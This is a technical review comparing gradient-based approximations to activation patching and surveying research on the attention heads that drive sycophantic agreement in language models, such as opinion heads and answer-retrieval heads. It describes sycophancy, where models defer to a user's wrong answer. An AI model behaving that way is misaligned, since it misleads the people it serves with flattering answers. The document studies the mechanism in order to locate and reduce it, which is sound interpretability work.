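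Kramár and colleagues recommend full AtP* for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the query-key correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. Researchers ranking heads for sycophantic agreement across many pairs can therefore skip GradDrop at first. GradDrop is more useful for explaining a single case, such as why the model switches its answer from helium to hydrogen.

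## Other corrections and what they cost

AtP* corrects the scores of queries and keys, but the score for a head's output still relies on a single gradient to predict how later layers respond. Other methods take gradients at more points, change the rules of the backward pass, add second derivatives, or use exact patches to measure the estimates' error. Any of them has to be worth its compute, because an exact patch of one head takes only one forward pass.

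### Averaging gradients between the two runs

The linear estimate fails when the slope changes between the opinion activation and the plain one. Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the way. Suppose a head's output moves in a straight line from one value to the other, so that $z(t) = z_{\text{opinion}} + t\,(z_{\text{plain}} - z_{\text{opinion}})$. Then

$$m(z_{\text{plain}}) - m(z_{\text{opinion}}) = (z_{\text{plain}} - z_{\text{opinion}}) \cdot \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\right|_{z(t)} dt$$

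This equation is exact if the experimenter changes only that head's output and lets the later layers respond. Errors arise because a computer can calculate the slope at only a few points.

The simplest version averages the slopes at the two endpoints. For the gated neuron that moves from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the slope at the start gives an estimate of 3 and the slope at the end gives 7. Their average is 5, the exact answer. Averaging is exact for any product of two numbers because the product's slope changes at a constant rate along a straight line. The slope of a softmax doesn't, so the saturated attention weight from the earlier example, whose score falls from 6 to −2, needs slopes from more points along the path.

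| Scores at which the slope is measured | Estimated change in weight |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.020 |
| 6 and −2 | −0.430 |
| 5, 3, 1 and −1 | −0.890 |
| Exact change | −0.878 |

Zhang and Wang count 10,240 backward passes per prompt to compute integrated gradients for Llama-3.1-8B by moving one head at a time, with ten points per head. That takes about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt and gives the true effect, so per-head integrated gradients is pointless as a replacement for it, though useful for judging other estimates.

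EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues proposed in 2024, moves everything at once. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used it to trace how an added vector makes a model refuse or comply. In the notation used here, the edge from component $u$ to the input $x_v$ of component $v$ gets the score

$$s_{u \to v} = (u_{\text{plain}} - u_{\text{opinion}}) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\right|_{e_{\text{opinion}} + \frac{i}{T}(e_{\text{plain}} - e_{\text{opinion}})}$$

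where $e$ is the prompt after the model has turned its tokens into vectors, and $T$ is the number of points. Cheng and colleagues used ten. Each point takes one forward and one backward pass and covers every edge. For 200 prompt pairs, ten points take about 6,400 forward-pass equivalents instead of 800. The difference would pay for exact checks of 28 more heads.

A variant blends activations instead of inputs, setting every component's output at each point to a mixture of its two stored values. With blended inputs, the model processes a mixture of the two prompts, and its response need not lie between its responses to the real ones. Blending inputs also requires prompts of equal length, so the plain prompt needs a neutral sentence in place of the opinion. Blending head outputs at the final token avoids this requirement.

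Moving everything at once also changes what the scores mean. For example, the neuron's gate and value, treated as two separate components, could be (1, 1) in the opinion run and (2, 3) in the plain run.

| Component | Exact effect of restoring it in the opinion run | Exact size of the effect of corrupting it in the plain run | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, 1 to 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Value, 1 to 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

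The joint score lies halfway between the denoising and noising results, because the other component has also moved part of the way. Zhang and Wang object that such scores mix the effect of one component with those of others. Their objection matters if the aim is to reproduce a denoising sweep. In this example, ordinary attribution patching estimates both denoising effects correctly, so averaging makes both scores less accurate. A joint score can still add candidates to a shortlist, since it gives a partial score to heads that matter in only one direction.

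Evenly spaced points can also waste passes. In the attention example with four points, the last two supply 88% of the estimate because the slope is nearly zero at the first two. EAP-GP, a 2025 method, was designed to reduce this saturation problem. Zhang and Wang credit it with more faithful circuits but left it out of their own comparisons.

### Changed backward rules

RelP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass as attribution patching. It replaces the gradient with a propagation coefficient $\rho$:

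$$s_{\text{RelP}} = (z_{\text{plain}} - z_{\text{opinion}}) \cdot \rho$$

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output among its inputs one layer at a time, using rules meant to keep the total unchanged. In practice, the experimenter runs an ordinary backward pass but treats some quantities as constants.

| Step | Ordinary gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|
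| Normalisation | Lets the scale change with the residual stream | Holds the scale constant |
| SiLU, which computes $z\,\sigma(z)$ | Lets both factors change | Holds $\sigma(z)$ constant |
| Gate times value | Uses the full gradient of the product | Uses half of it |

The rule for gates works best when a patch switches a neuron off. If the gate and value move from (2, 3) to (0, 0), the gradient gives −12, and halving it gives the exact change of −6. If they move from (1, 1) to (2, 3), half the gradient is 1.5, which is further from the exact change of 5 than the ordinary estimate of 3. A neuron that starts at (0, 0) still scores zero. RelP could therefore miss neurons that are inactive in the opinion run and active in the plain run, so it is sensible to score both directions.

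Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on the recipient-naming task, scoring whole attention outputs, whole MLP outputs and the residual stream. Each cell below gives the correlation with exact patching for attribution patching, then for RelP.

| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
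| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

The results for Qwen2-7B are more relevant to sycophancy research than the large rise from 0.006 to 0.956, because that research mostly uses models of about that size. RelP still left much of the variation in Qwen2-7B unexplained. The researchers used no special rule for attention, so saturated attention may be part of the reason. They also didn't test single heads, and whole layers take so little compute to patch exactly that an approximation is less useful for them.

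RelP looks more useful for sparse autoencoder features, which are numerous. Its feature circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M were about as faithful to the model's behaviour as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

GIM, by Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass through softmax. Suppose a head at the final token divides its attention evenly between the "(B)" in the list of options and the "(B)" in the user's sentence, and copying either has the same effect on the output. Slightly lowering one attention score moves weight to the other token, so the output doesn't change and the gradient for each score is zero. Zhang and Wang describe GIM as removing the part of the gradient that reflects this self-repair. According to Zhang and colleagues, GIM also adjusts gradients through normalisation.

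Zero is the correct result for a small change to one score, but it doesn't show that the two tokens matter together. Removing self-repair from the gradient could therefore help find a group of components while making estimates for single patches worse. Zhang and Wang's results are consistent with this. In 12 of 13 comparisons, GIM had significantly larger errors than attribution patching on the five strongest heads. On factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM's average overlap with the exact top five was 24.4%, compared with 46.2% for attribution patching.

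In a smaller test on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. Most heads have little effect, so this median is weak evidence about the error on the heads an experimenter wants to find.

### Second-order terms

Zhang and Wang propose adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta$ for the change in activation, $g$ for the gradient and $H$ for the table of second derivatives, the corrected score is

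$$s_{\text{HVP}} = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H \delta$$

For the gated neuron, $\delta = (1, 2)$ and $H$ has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere. The new term is ½(1 × 2 + 2 × 1) = 2, so the score rises from 3 to 5, which is the exact value.

The experimenter never has to calculate the whole of $H$. A Hessian-vector product (HVP) gives $H\delta$ directly:

1. Run a backward pass to get $g$, and keep the record of how the software calculated it.
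2. Take the dot product of $g$ and $\delta$, with $\delta$ held fixed. The result is a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the activation. This gives $H\delta$.
4. Take the dot product with $\delta$, halve it and add it to the ordinary score.

A single correction can be poor when the patch is large. The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal parts and recalculates both derivatives at the start of each:

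$$s_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[g_k \cdot \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{T} H_k\, \delta\right]$$

For a smooth function, the error bound shrinks as $1/K^2$. In the saturated attention example, the estimated change is −0.098 with one step and −0.949 with four, while the exact change is −0.878.

Zhang and Wang tested heads on the tasks described earlier. The table gives the error for the five strongest heads, as a share of the range of exact effects.

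| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Per-head integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, naming a recipient | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming a recipient | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, completing a fact | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
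| Pythia-410M, naming a recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

On the task of naming a recipient, the correction worked well for two of the three models, but in Pythia-410M a single step more than doubled the error. On factual completion, most of the error remained even after five steps. Curvature may not explain the remaining error, because per-head integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on Pythia-410M their error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. A mismatch between the interpolated path and the exact patch could keep the error from falling, and so could rounding. Zhang and Wang treat integrated gradients as the upper limit on accuracy and don't explain why that limit is so low.

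Better scores did improve some head rankings. On 200 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to complete the end year of a war (the Greater-Than task), attribution patching found 70.1% of the top five heads, one step found 72.5% and five steps found 83.2%. For the top 20, five steps raised the share only from 49.1% to 53.8%. One step moved the head that detects repeated names from 27th under attribution patching to 12th, so a shortlist of 20 would now include it. Its score rose from 0.174 to 0.404, still well below the exact 0.765.

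#### Flagging unreliable scores

The same second-order term gives a reliability score:

$$R = \frac{|\delta^{T} H \delta|}{2\,|g \cdot \delta|}$$

$R$ compares the missing term with the original estimate, so a high value means the estimate may be unreliable. $R$ is 2/3 for the gated neuron and about 4 for the saturated attention weight. Zhang and Wang's screen-flag-fix procedure scores all components with attribution patching, flags those whose $R$ exceeds a threshold, and corrects only those.

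A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The flagged estimates included 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. On GPT-2 Small, correcting the components above a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with a reported 28% of the computation.

Flagging heads saves little compute with the one-step correction, because calculating $R$ already requires the Hessian-vector product, and correcting the score then takes only one addition. Flagging saves compute only if the flagged heads are then passed to a method that needs more compute than this correction. Exact patching is the obvious choice because it removes the error.

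#### Why the cost depends on separate products

Zhang and Wang argue that the correction suits large models because one product can cover all components. In their measurements, it took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching. But a product that changes all components together also includes their interactions. If the gate and value are separate components, neither needs a correction, yet the combined product adds 1 to each score, making them 2 and 3, the same as the joint scores above.

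These interactions can be large. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the combined size of a head's interactions with all other heads was a median of 77 times the head's own curvature. Calculating a separate product for each head leaves out the interactions, but exact patching is faster. In the same model, one product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because the patches ran in batches and the products ran one at a time.

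Tests on neurons in Gemma-2-9B gave a similar result. Correcting 256 neurons in a layer with five steps took about 169 seconds, while exact patching of all 14,336 neurons took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task. Zhang and Wang recommend the one-step correction for models of 8B parameters or more, but these timings favor exact patching whenever the aim is to measure components one at a time.

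### Learning from exact patches

Guided-AP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses exact patches to estimate the error in scores that the experimenter hasn't checked. For a single prompt, the procedure for one MLP layer is:

1. Score every neuron with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by absolute score into eight equal groups, and patch eight random neurons from each group exactly.
3. Subtract the estimates from the exact effects and take the median of these 64 errors.
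4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the highest absolute scores, and use their exact effects.
5. Add the median error to the scores of all neurons not yet patched.

The random sample matters because strong neurons have atypical errors. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error of the highest-scoring neurons, the shift increased the total error in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

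On the same three tasks they used to test AtP*, the researchers compared Guided-AP with using the same running time to check the top-ranked neurons exactly. Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. Some of the shared error may be numerical. When the researchers recalculated the reference logits at 64-bit precision, the improvement on Gemma's recipient task fell from 17% to 10%.

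This version does little to improve a shortlist of neurons. Adding the same number to all unchecked scores leaves their signed order unchanged, and on Gemma both methods already found nearly all of the ten strongest neurons. This version is more useful for estimating the total or typical effect of many neurons that nobody will check individually.

For many prompts, Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component. Let $\bar{s}_i$ be a head's average score over the new prompts and $C_i$ the set of earlier prompts on which the experimenter patched it exactly. With $\Delta_{pi}$ for the exact effect and $s_{pi}$ for the estimate on prompt $p$, the corrected average is

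$$\bar{s}_i + \frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{p \in C_i}(\Delta_{pi} - s_{pi})$$

This correction can change the ranking because it adjusts each head separately. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 50 earlier prompts, 1,600 exact patches and 100 new prompts per task. On factual completion, the error in the average effects fell by 75% and 79%, even though the patches covered fewer than a fifth of the heads. When the task was to name a recipient, the correction raised the error in Qwen2.5 by 52%. The tests did not establish that it helped find the ten strongest heads on any task.

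The failure probably comes from how the researchers chose the patches. They took the highest-scoring heads on each prompt, so a head's measured errors came from prompts where its score was unusually high. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If a head's true average error is 0.02 and the measured average is 0.05, applying the correction leaves a larger error of 0.03 in the opposite direction.

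Where the correction helps, Zhang and colleagues estimate that its benefit outweighs the extra compute after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. In a study of sycophantic agreement with 200 usable questions, that compute would be better used for more exact checks.

### Whether better scores give better circuits

MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests groups of edges instead of individual scores. The evaluator keeps the highest-scoring edges, sets the others to their values from the contrasting run, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. It repeats this for circuits of different sizes.

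Two numbers summarise the results. CPR is the area under the curve of recovered performance, and higher is better. Because it uses signed scores, it leaves out edges that work against the correct answer, and its value can exceed 1. CMD ranks edges by absolute score and measures how far the circuits depart from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better.

Cheng and colleagues describe EAP-IG as state of the art based on MIB. Zhang and Wang later ran the public evaluator on six combinations of model and task. Their five-step correction, calculated separately for each edge, beat edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six. The table shows the one exception and the three multiple-choice settings, which are closest in format to the helium question.

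| Setting | Measure | EAP | EAP-IG | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | CPR | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| | CMD | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | CPR | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| | CMD | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Easy) | CPR | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.94 |
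| | CMD | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-2-2B, naming a recipient | CPR | 1.28 | 3.29 | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| | CMD | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

More accurate scores often gave better circuits, but not always. EAP-IG had a higher CPR than EAP in all six settings, but a worse CMD in all three that used Gemma. One reason may be that the evaluator replaces many edges at once, so the result depends on interactions that are missed when each edge is scored in isolation. These runs did not include RelP, GIM or Guided-AP, so they can't be used to rank all the methods discussed here.

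*Beyond Patching* ranks components without contrasting prompts, by how consistent their weights' gradients are across paraphrases of a task. It reports rankings comparable to or better than those of EAP methods on twelve tasks in two small models. The approach fits sycophancy poorly because it lacks the contrast between the plain and opinion runs, which separates the effect of the user's opinion from the rest of the task.

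### Choosing a correction

For heads in models of about 8B parameters, exact patching may be fast enough that no correction is needed. Zhang and colleagues measured about 0.009 seconds per patch for short factual prompts in Qwen3-8B on an H100 graphics card. At that rate, patching 1,024 heads on 200 questions, or 204,800 patches, would take about half an hour. A real sweep would take longer because multiple-choice questions are longer, but probably hours rather than days.

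None of the tests in this section used sycophantic prompts, so the choices below are based on results from other tasks and on the compute requirements calculated above.

| Component | Model size | Budget | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head outputs at the final token | Up to about 9B | A few GPU-hours | Patch every head exactly |
| Head outputs at the final token | 70B | Too small for an exact sweep | Combine the top heads from both patching directions, then patch as many as possible exactly |
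| Queries and keys | Any | Any | Recalculate the softmax, as in AtP* |
| MLP neurons, after the activation function | Any | Small | Attribution patching, then exact checks of the top neurons |
| MLP neurons, for total or typical effects | 9B to 32B | A few hundred exact patches per layer | Guided-AP for single prompts |
| Whole layers at the final token | Any | One pass per layer and prompt | Exact patching |
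| Sparse autoencoder features | Small | One backward pass per prompt | RelP, then exact checks |
| Edges between components | Any | About ten backward passes per prompt | EAP-IG, then a test of the whole circuit |
| Average effects of heads | About 8B | Thousands of prompts | Guided-AP for many prompts, checked on held-out exact patches |

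## The heads that exact patching finds behind agreement

Judging a gradient estimate requires an exact ranking to compare it with. The most complete one for sycophantic agreement comes from Chen and colleagues, who patched every attention head in three models at the final token. They patched from the plain run into the opinion run, and separately into the run with swapped labels. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found two groups of heads. Opinion heads, before layer 17, bring the user's stated answer to the final token. Answer retrieval heads, from layer 17 on, write the answer the model is about to give.

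### Two stages in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Chen and colleagues located the boundary between the groups with two tests on the whole residual stream at the final token. The first, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to the stream after each layer, as if the model ended there. Up to layer 16 (counting from 0), all four letters have a probability near 25%. After that, the probability rises sharply for the correct letter in the plain run and for the user's letter in the opinion run.

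The logit lens can only read information that is already in the form of an answer. The second test, patching the residual stream layer by layer, also detects information in other forms. When the prompt's labels are swapped, patching has almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from that layer on, but when the prompt contains an opinion, the effect begins around layer 12. The final token therefore holds information that favors the user's answer several layers before the model retrieves any answer.

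Patching single heads shows the same pattern. After the boundary, a head's effect in one contrast correlates strongly with its effect in the other (r = 0.85), as expected if these heads retrieve answers whether or not the user states an opinion. Before the boundary, the correlation is only 0.26, and some heads have a large effect only when the user states an opinion.

Chen and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an answer from a head's output. In the opinion run, the user's answer was easy to read from the opinion heads, but the correct answer was not. The answer retrieval heads encoded whichever answer the model went on to give.

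An approximate method has to find the early group in particular. Its ranking of all 1,024 heads could agree well with exact patching even if it found only the retrieval heads, which would be just as prominent in a model that was never sycophantic.

### Switching off the opinion heads

Screening kept only questions on which the opinion changes the model's answer, so the sycophancy rate in the opinion run starts at 100%. Patching the four strongest opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct together lowered the rate to 13.5%, and patching more heads changed it little.

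Four heads can do this even though each has a modest effect. Chen and colleagues found an average effect of about 0.12 for the ten strongest early heads, so four such heads would recover nearly half of the gap between the runs if their effects add. If the opinion moves the logit difference from +3 to −2, recovering 0.4 of the gap brings it back to zero.

The table compares these results with the effect of zeroing single heads. Accuracy in the opinion run starts at zero. The largest gain and the largest loss may come from different heads.

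| Model | Sycophancy rate after patching the strongest heads | Largest accuracy gain in the opinion run from zeroing one head | Largest accuracy loss in the plain run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

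Zeroing several heads at once removed most of the sycophancy in Llama with little loss of plain accuracy. Chen and colleagues added heads in order of their individual results, starting with the highest combined accuracy over the two runs. This order favors heads that do little besides carry the opinion.

Mistral and Gemma have the same two stages, with retrieval starting at layers 18 and 28 respectively, but their opinion signal is spread over more heads than Llama's. A shortlist long enough for Llama could therefore be too short for another model. The spread also makes it harder for an approximation to pick the right heads, because the cut-off falls among heads with similar scores, where small errors change the order.

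### Other wordings and pushback

Chen and colleagues repeated the patching in Llama with other prompts to see whether the same early heads ranked highest. They compared the first three formats below with the original single-turn prompts, and pushback with the two-turn conversation in which the user proposes an answer.

| Prompt format | Correlation of early-head effects | Heads shared between the two top tens |
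|---|---|---|
| Free-form trivia questions | 0.85 | 8 |
| Opinion stated in a second turn | 0.73 | 8 |
| Opinion that describes the answer in other words | 0.86 | 8 |
| Pushback ("Are you sure?") | 0.27 | 4 |

The first three results make it unlikely that the heads respond only to answer letters or to one wording. They also suggest a realistic limit on how closely an approximation can match exact patching. If exact patching on a different prompt format changes two of the top ten heads, a gradient ranking that misses two matches the original top ten about as well as exact patching on the other format does.

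The two sets of ten heads share four, far more than the roughly 0.2 that two random sets of ten from the 544 early heads would share on average, so Chen and colleagues go slightly too far in calling the pushback heads a distinct set. Even so, the heads that appear only under pushback behave differently. Several of them encode the model's original correct answer in the second turn, and patching them helps to restore it. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the first answer, which allows the model to give a different one.

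Earlier searches mostly used pushback. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) used path patching to rank heads by their effect on the output logits and examined the top 64. It compared where these heads and others attend from the final token, including how much they attend to a challenge such as "I don't think that's right". Attention patterns alone don't prove that a head matters, so it also replaced the heads' outputs with their averages. Genadi and colleagues later used linear probes to detect sycophancy in the outputs of attention heads, and found that the influential heads attend disproportionately to the user's expressions of doubt. Judging by the table, the heads from these two studies should resemble the pushback heads more than the opinion heads, so they are a poor reference for an attribution ranking based on stated opinions.

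### What the opinion heads pass on

The opinion heads don't seem to copy text the way induction heads do. Induction heads attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copy it. Chen and colleagues scored every head in Llama on both the attending and the copying, using random sequences of tokens that repeat. Seven of the 1,024 heads were in the top 5% on both scores, and none of the seven was one of the ten opinion heads. In Mistral and Gemma, a few opinion heads attended like induction heads, but none copied like one.

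A second experiment tested whether an opinion head carries the answer itself or only a reference to it. Chen and colleagues took two unrelated trivia questions, each with its own false opinion, and moved a head's output from one prompt to the other. If the output contained the answer "Sydney", moving it should make "Sydney" more probable in the second prompt. Moving the output of answer retrieval heads had this effect, but the effect was only about a fifth as large for opinion heads. This suggests that opinion heads pass on something like "the answer the user named", which a later step looks up. The test isn't conclusive, because an early head also depends on later heads to turn its output into an answer, and these might not respond normally in an unrelated prompt.

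The opinion heads exist before assistant training. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads are the same in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Assistant training barely changed the late heads' average effect (0.117 before and 0.118 after), but it more than doubled the effect of the chat model's ten strongest early heads (from 0.051 to 0.116). Training thus seems to have strengthened an existing route for the opinion and left answer retrieval almost unchanged.

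### Heads that respond to false statements

Pandey's contrast between correct and false opinions picks out heads with a different role. The main ranking uses the size of the change in a head's output. If $\bar{z}$ is a head's average output over 200 prompts, before the output matrix $W_O$, its score is

$$w = \left\| W_O\,(\bar{z}_{\text{false opinion}} - \bar{z}_{\text{correct opinion}}) \right\|$$

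This takes very little compute, but it has no sign and doesn't measure whether later layers use the change. Pandey found only moderate agreement with exact patching in small models.

Pandey ranked the heads again on a task the paper calls factual lying, in which the model has to judge whether a statement is true or false. Across twelve models, the two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. The overlap seems to depend on judging correctness. In Gemma-2-2B, the rankings shared 13 of 15 heads, but only 5 of 15 when the second task required no such judgement.

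Exact patching supports the overlap less evenly. Pandey ran it on three models.

| Model | Shared heads, ranked by size of output change | Shared heads, ranked by exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 of 19 | 11 of 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 of 32 | 3 of 15 |

Three shared heads out of 15 is still well above the 0.2 expected by chance. But in the one model that Chen and colleagues also studied, most of the heads that matter for sycophancy in Pandey's contrast are not the ones that matter for judging statements.

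Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. Accuracy also held steady in Qwen2.5-32B, at 68.5% before and 67.5% after. In Qwen3-8B it was 50% both times. This is weak evidence that the model kept its ability to tell true statements from false ones, since guessing would also give 50% if half the statements are true.

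#### The norm-matched controls

Zeroing heads whose output matrices have a large norm might disrupt the model regardless of what information those heads carry. To rule this out, Pandey compared the shared heads with random heads whose output matrices have the same norm. The table shows how much zeroing each set changes the logit difference (agreeing minus disagreeing), so a positive number means that zeroing increased agreement.

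| Model | Shared heads | Norm-matched random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |

The shared heads have the larger effect in every model, though the margin is small in Mistral-7B. The control is weaker than it looks because it matches the size of the matrix but not the size of the change in output, which is what ranked the shared heads highest. A stricter control would use heads whose outputs change just as much between correct and false opinions but that don't appear in the ranking for factual lying.

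Qwen3-8B is the only model in which zeroing the shared heads reduced agreement. Its sycophancy rate fell by 61 percentage points. Pandey attributes such differences to the model's baseline, and Qwen3-8B's rate started at 100%, so it couldn't rise. But that doesn't explain why the logit difference, which has no such limit, also fell. The shared heads in Qwen3-8B seem to support agreement on balance.

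#### Mean-ablation at 70B

Replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had clear effects in the Gemma models but not in Llama-3.1-70B. There, averaging out 57 of the 5,120 heads raised the sycophancy rate by 3.5 percentage points, which Pandey could not distinguish from the effect of averaging out random heads. He attributes this to redundancy, with so many other routes carrying the same signal that losing 1% of the heads makes little difference. This is plausible, but the confidence interval runs from −10 to +17 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a considerable effect.

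For Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey attributes the result to a low baseline, since the model agreed with only 3.5% of false opinions and so had little room to change. But the rate had plenty of room to rise, and ablation did raise sycophancy in Gemma. A different intervention, which removes an average "sycophancy direction" from the residual stream, raised it by 27 points. Zeroing the shared heads also shifted the logit difference by +4.60, as the table above shows. Redundancy alone cannot easily explain this, because a backup that compensates for an averaged output should also help when the output is zero. Zeroing may disturb the model more than averaging does, since later layers never receive a zero from these heads in normal use.

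Exact patching of the whole group still shifted agreement at 70B, by −0.74 in Llama-3.1-70B and by +3.73 in Llama-3.3-70B, where random heads shifted it by only +0.12. Finding no ablation effect in a large model therefore doesn't show that the heads are irrelevant. The same kind of shortlist can also have opposite net effects in two models that share their base weights.

### Why ablation has opposite effects

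Ablating the selected heads lowers sycophancy in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and raises it in Pandey's Gemma experiment, most likely because the two contrasts select heads with opposite roles. Chen and colleagues' early heads pass information about the user's preferred answer to the rest of the model, which falls back on its own answer without them. Many of Pandey's heads seem to respond to the user being wrong, so ablating them removes a signal that leads the model to disagree.

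Pandey's own results mostly support Chen and colleagues' objection that this contrast selects heads for truthfulness. In Gemma, the shared direction promotes words like "neither" and "none" when the user is wrong, and "yep" and "agreed" when the user is right. A head that promotes "none" in response to a false claim works against sycophancy.

Pandey would accept much of this, since the paper's main claim is that models detect the error and agree anyway. But Pandey also concludes that the heads which detect a false statement drive agreement with it. The Gemma result contradicts that conclusion, at least for the group as a whole, because removing heads that drive agreement should reduce agreement. The Qwen3-8B result fits the conclusion better. A size-based ranking could easily have put both kinds of head on the same list, in proportions that vary by model.

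The samples also differ in their starting sycophancy rates. Chen and colleagues' rate starts at 100% and cannot rise, while Gemma's starts at 28% and can rise or fall. Chen and colleagues' models choose a letter, while Pandey's say whether the user is right, so damage that makes a model say "yes" more often would look like sycophancy only in Pandey's format. Zeroing both sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and testing each set on both formats would distinguish these explanations.

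### Why the sign of a score matters

A positive score is easy to misread because it can indicate opposite effects on sycophancy in the two studies. In the patches by Chen and colleagues, it marks a head whose restoration reduces sycophancy. Pandey patches from a correct-opinion run into a false-opinion run. Patching a head that detects errors then makes the Sydney user look like the Canberra user, so the model becomes more likely to say yes. This increases sycophancy, but the score is still positive if it measures recovery toward the source run.

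Taking absolute values hides the direction of a head's effect, even within one contrast. Suppose that in the opinion run, an opinion head lowers the logit difference by 2 and an error-detecting head raises it by 2, and that neither has any effect in the plain run. An unsigned ranking places them side by side. Zeroing the opinion head raises the logit difference by 2, but zeroing both heads leaves it unchanged, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

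In Chen and colleagues' data, some of the pushback heads have negative scores when the user proposes an answer and positive scores when the user only expresses doubt. Ranking heads by absolute score could put such a head near the top in both conditions and make the two mechanisms look more alike than they are. An approximation therefore has to reproduce the signs of the scores as well as their order, and an ablation test should keep positive and negative heads separate.

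### How the answer heads change course

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied a closely related failure, in which a passage arguing for a wrong option persuades the model to choose it. The clean prompt replaces the passage with a neutral sentence. They patched every head and MLP layer in four model families and found a few middle-layer heads that restored the correct answer. In Llama-3, the strongest was head 24 in layer 17, which is also the layer where retrieval begins in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

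These decision heads copy the option they attend to. When Sun and colleagues restored only the Llama head's attention pattern and left everything it could copy unchanged, the probability of the correct answer rose by 42.1 points on average. Restoring the head's whole output raised it by 47.3 points, so the attention pattern accounted for nearly 90% of the head's effect.

If opinion heads redirect retrieval heads in the same way, saturated attention could cause attribution patching's gradient estimate to greatly underestimate the effect of the opinion heads, which are the heads an experimenter most wants to find.

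Sun and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream of the option tokens largely determines which option a decision head selects. The redirection starts several layers earlier, where heads attend to keywords in the persuasive passage and change the options' values along this direction. Increasing an option's value made the model choose it more often. Chen and colleagues criticise the study for tracing this stage only to a band of layers. Sun and colleagues do report that patching a small set of heads in those layers together changes the answer, but they describe the individual heads in less detail than the decision heads.

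This route affects the option tokens, so patching only the final token cannot locate the heads that start it. The route works only when the persuasive text comes before the options. An opinion placed after the options must affect the answer another way, such as through the early heads that write to the final token.

Sun and colleagues describe the effect as strikingly sparse, but their measure, the change in the probability of the correct answer, exaggerates the sparsity. If the correct answer's logit is 4 below that of the user's answer, a head that closes the gap by 1 adds about 0.03 to the probability, while a head that closes it by 4 adds 0.48. The second head's effect is four times as large in logits but sixteen times as large in probability, so the weaker heads would stand out more if effects were measured in logits.

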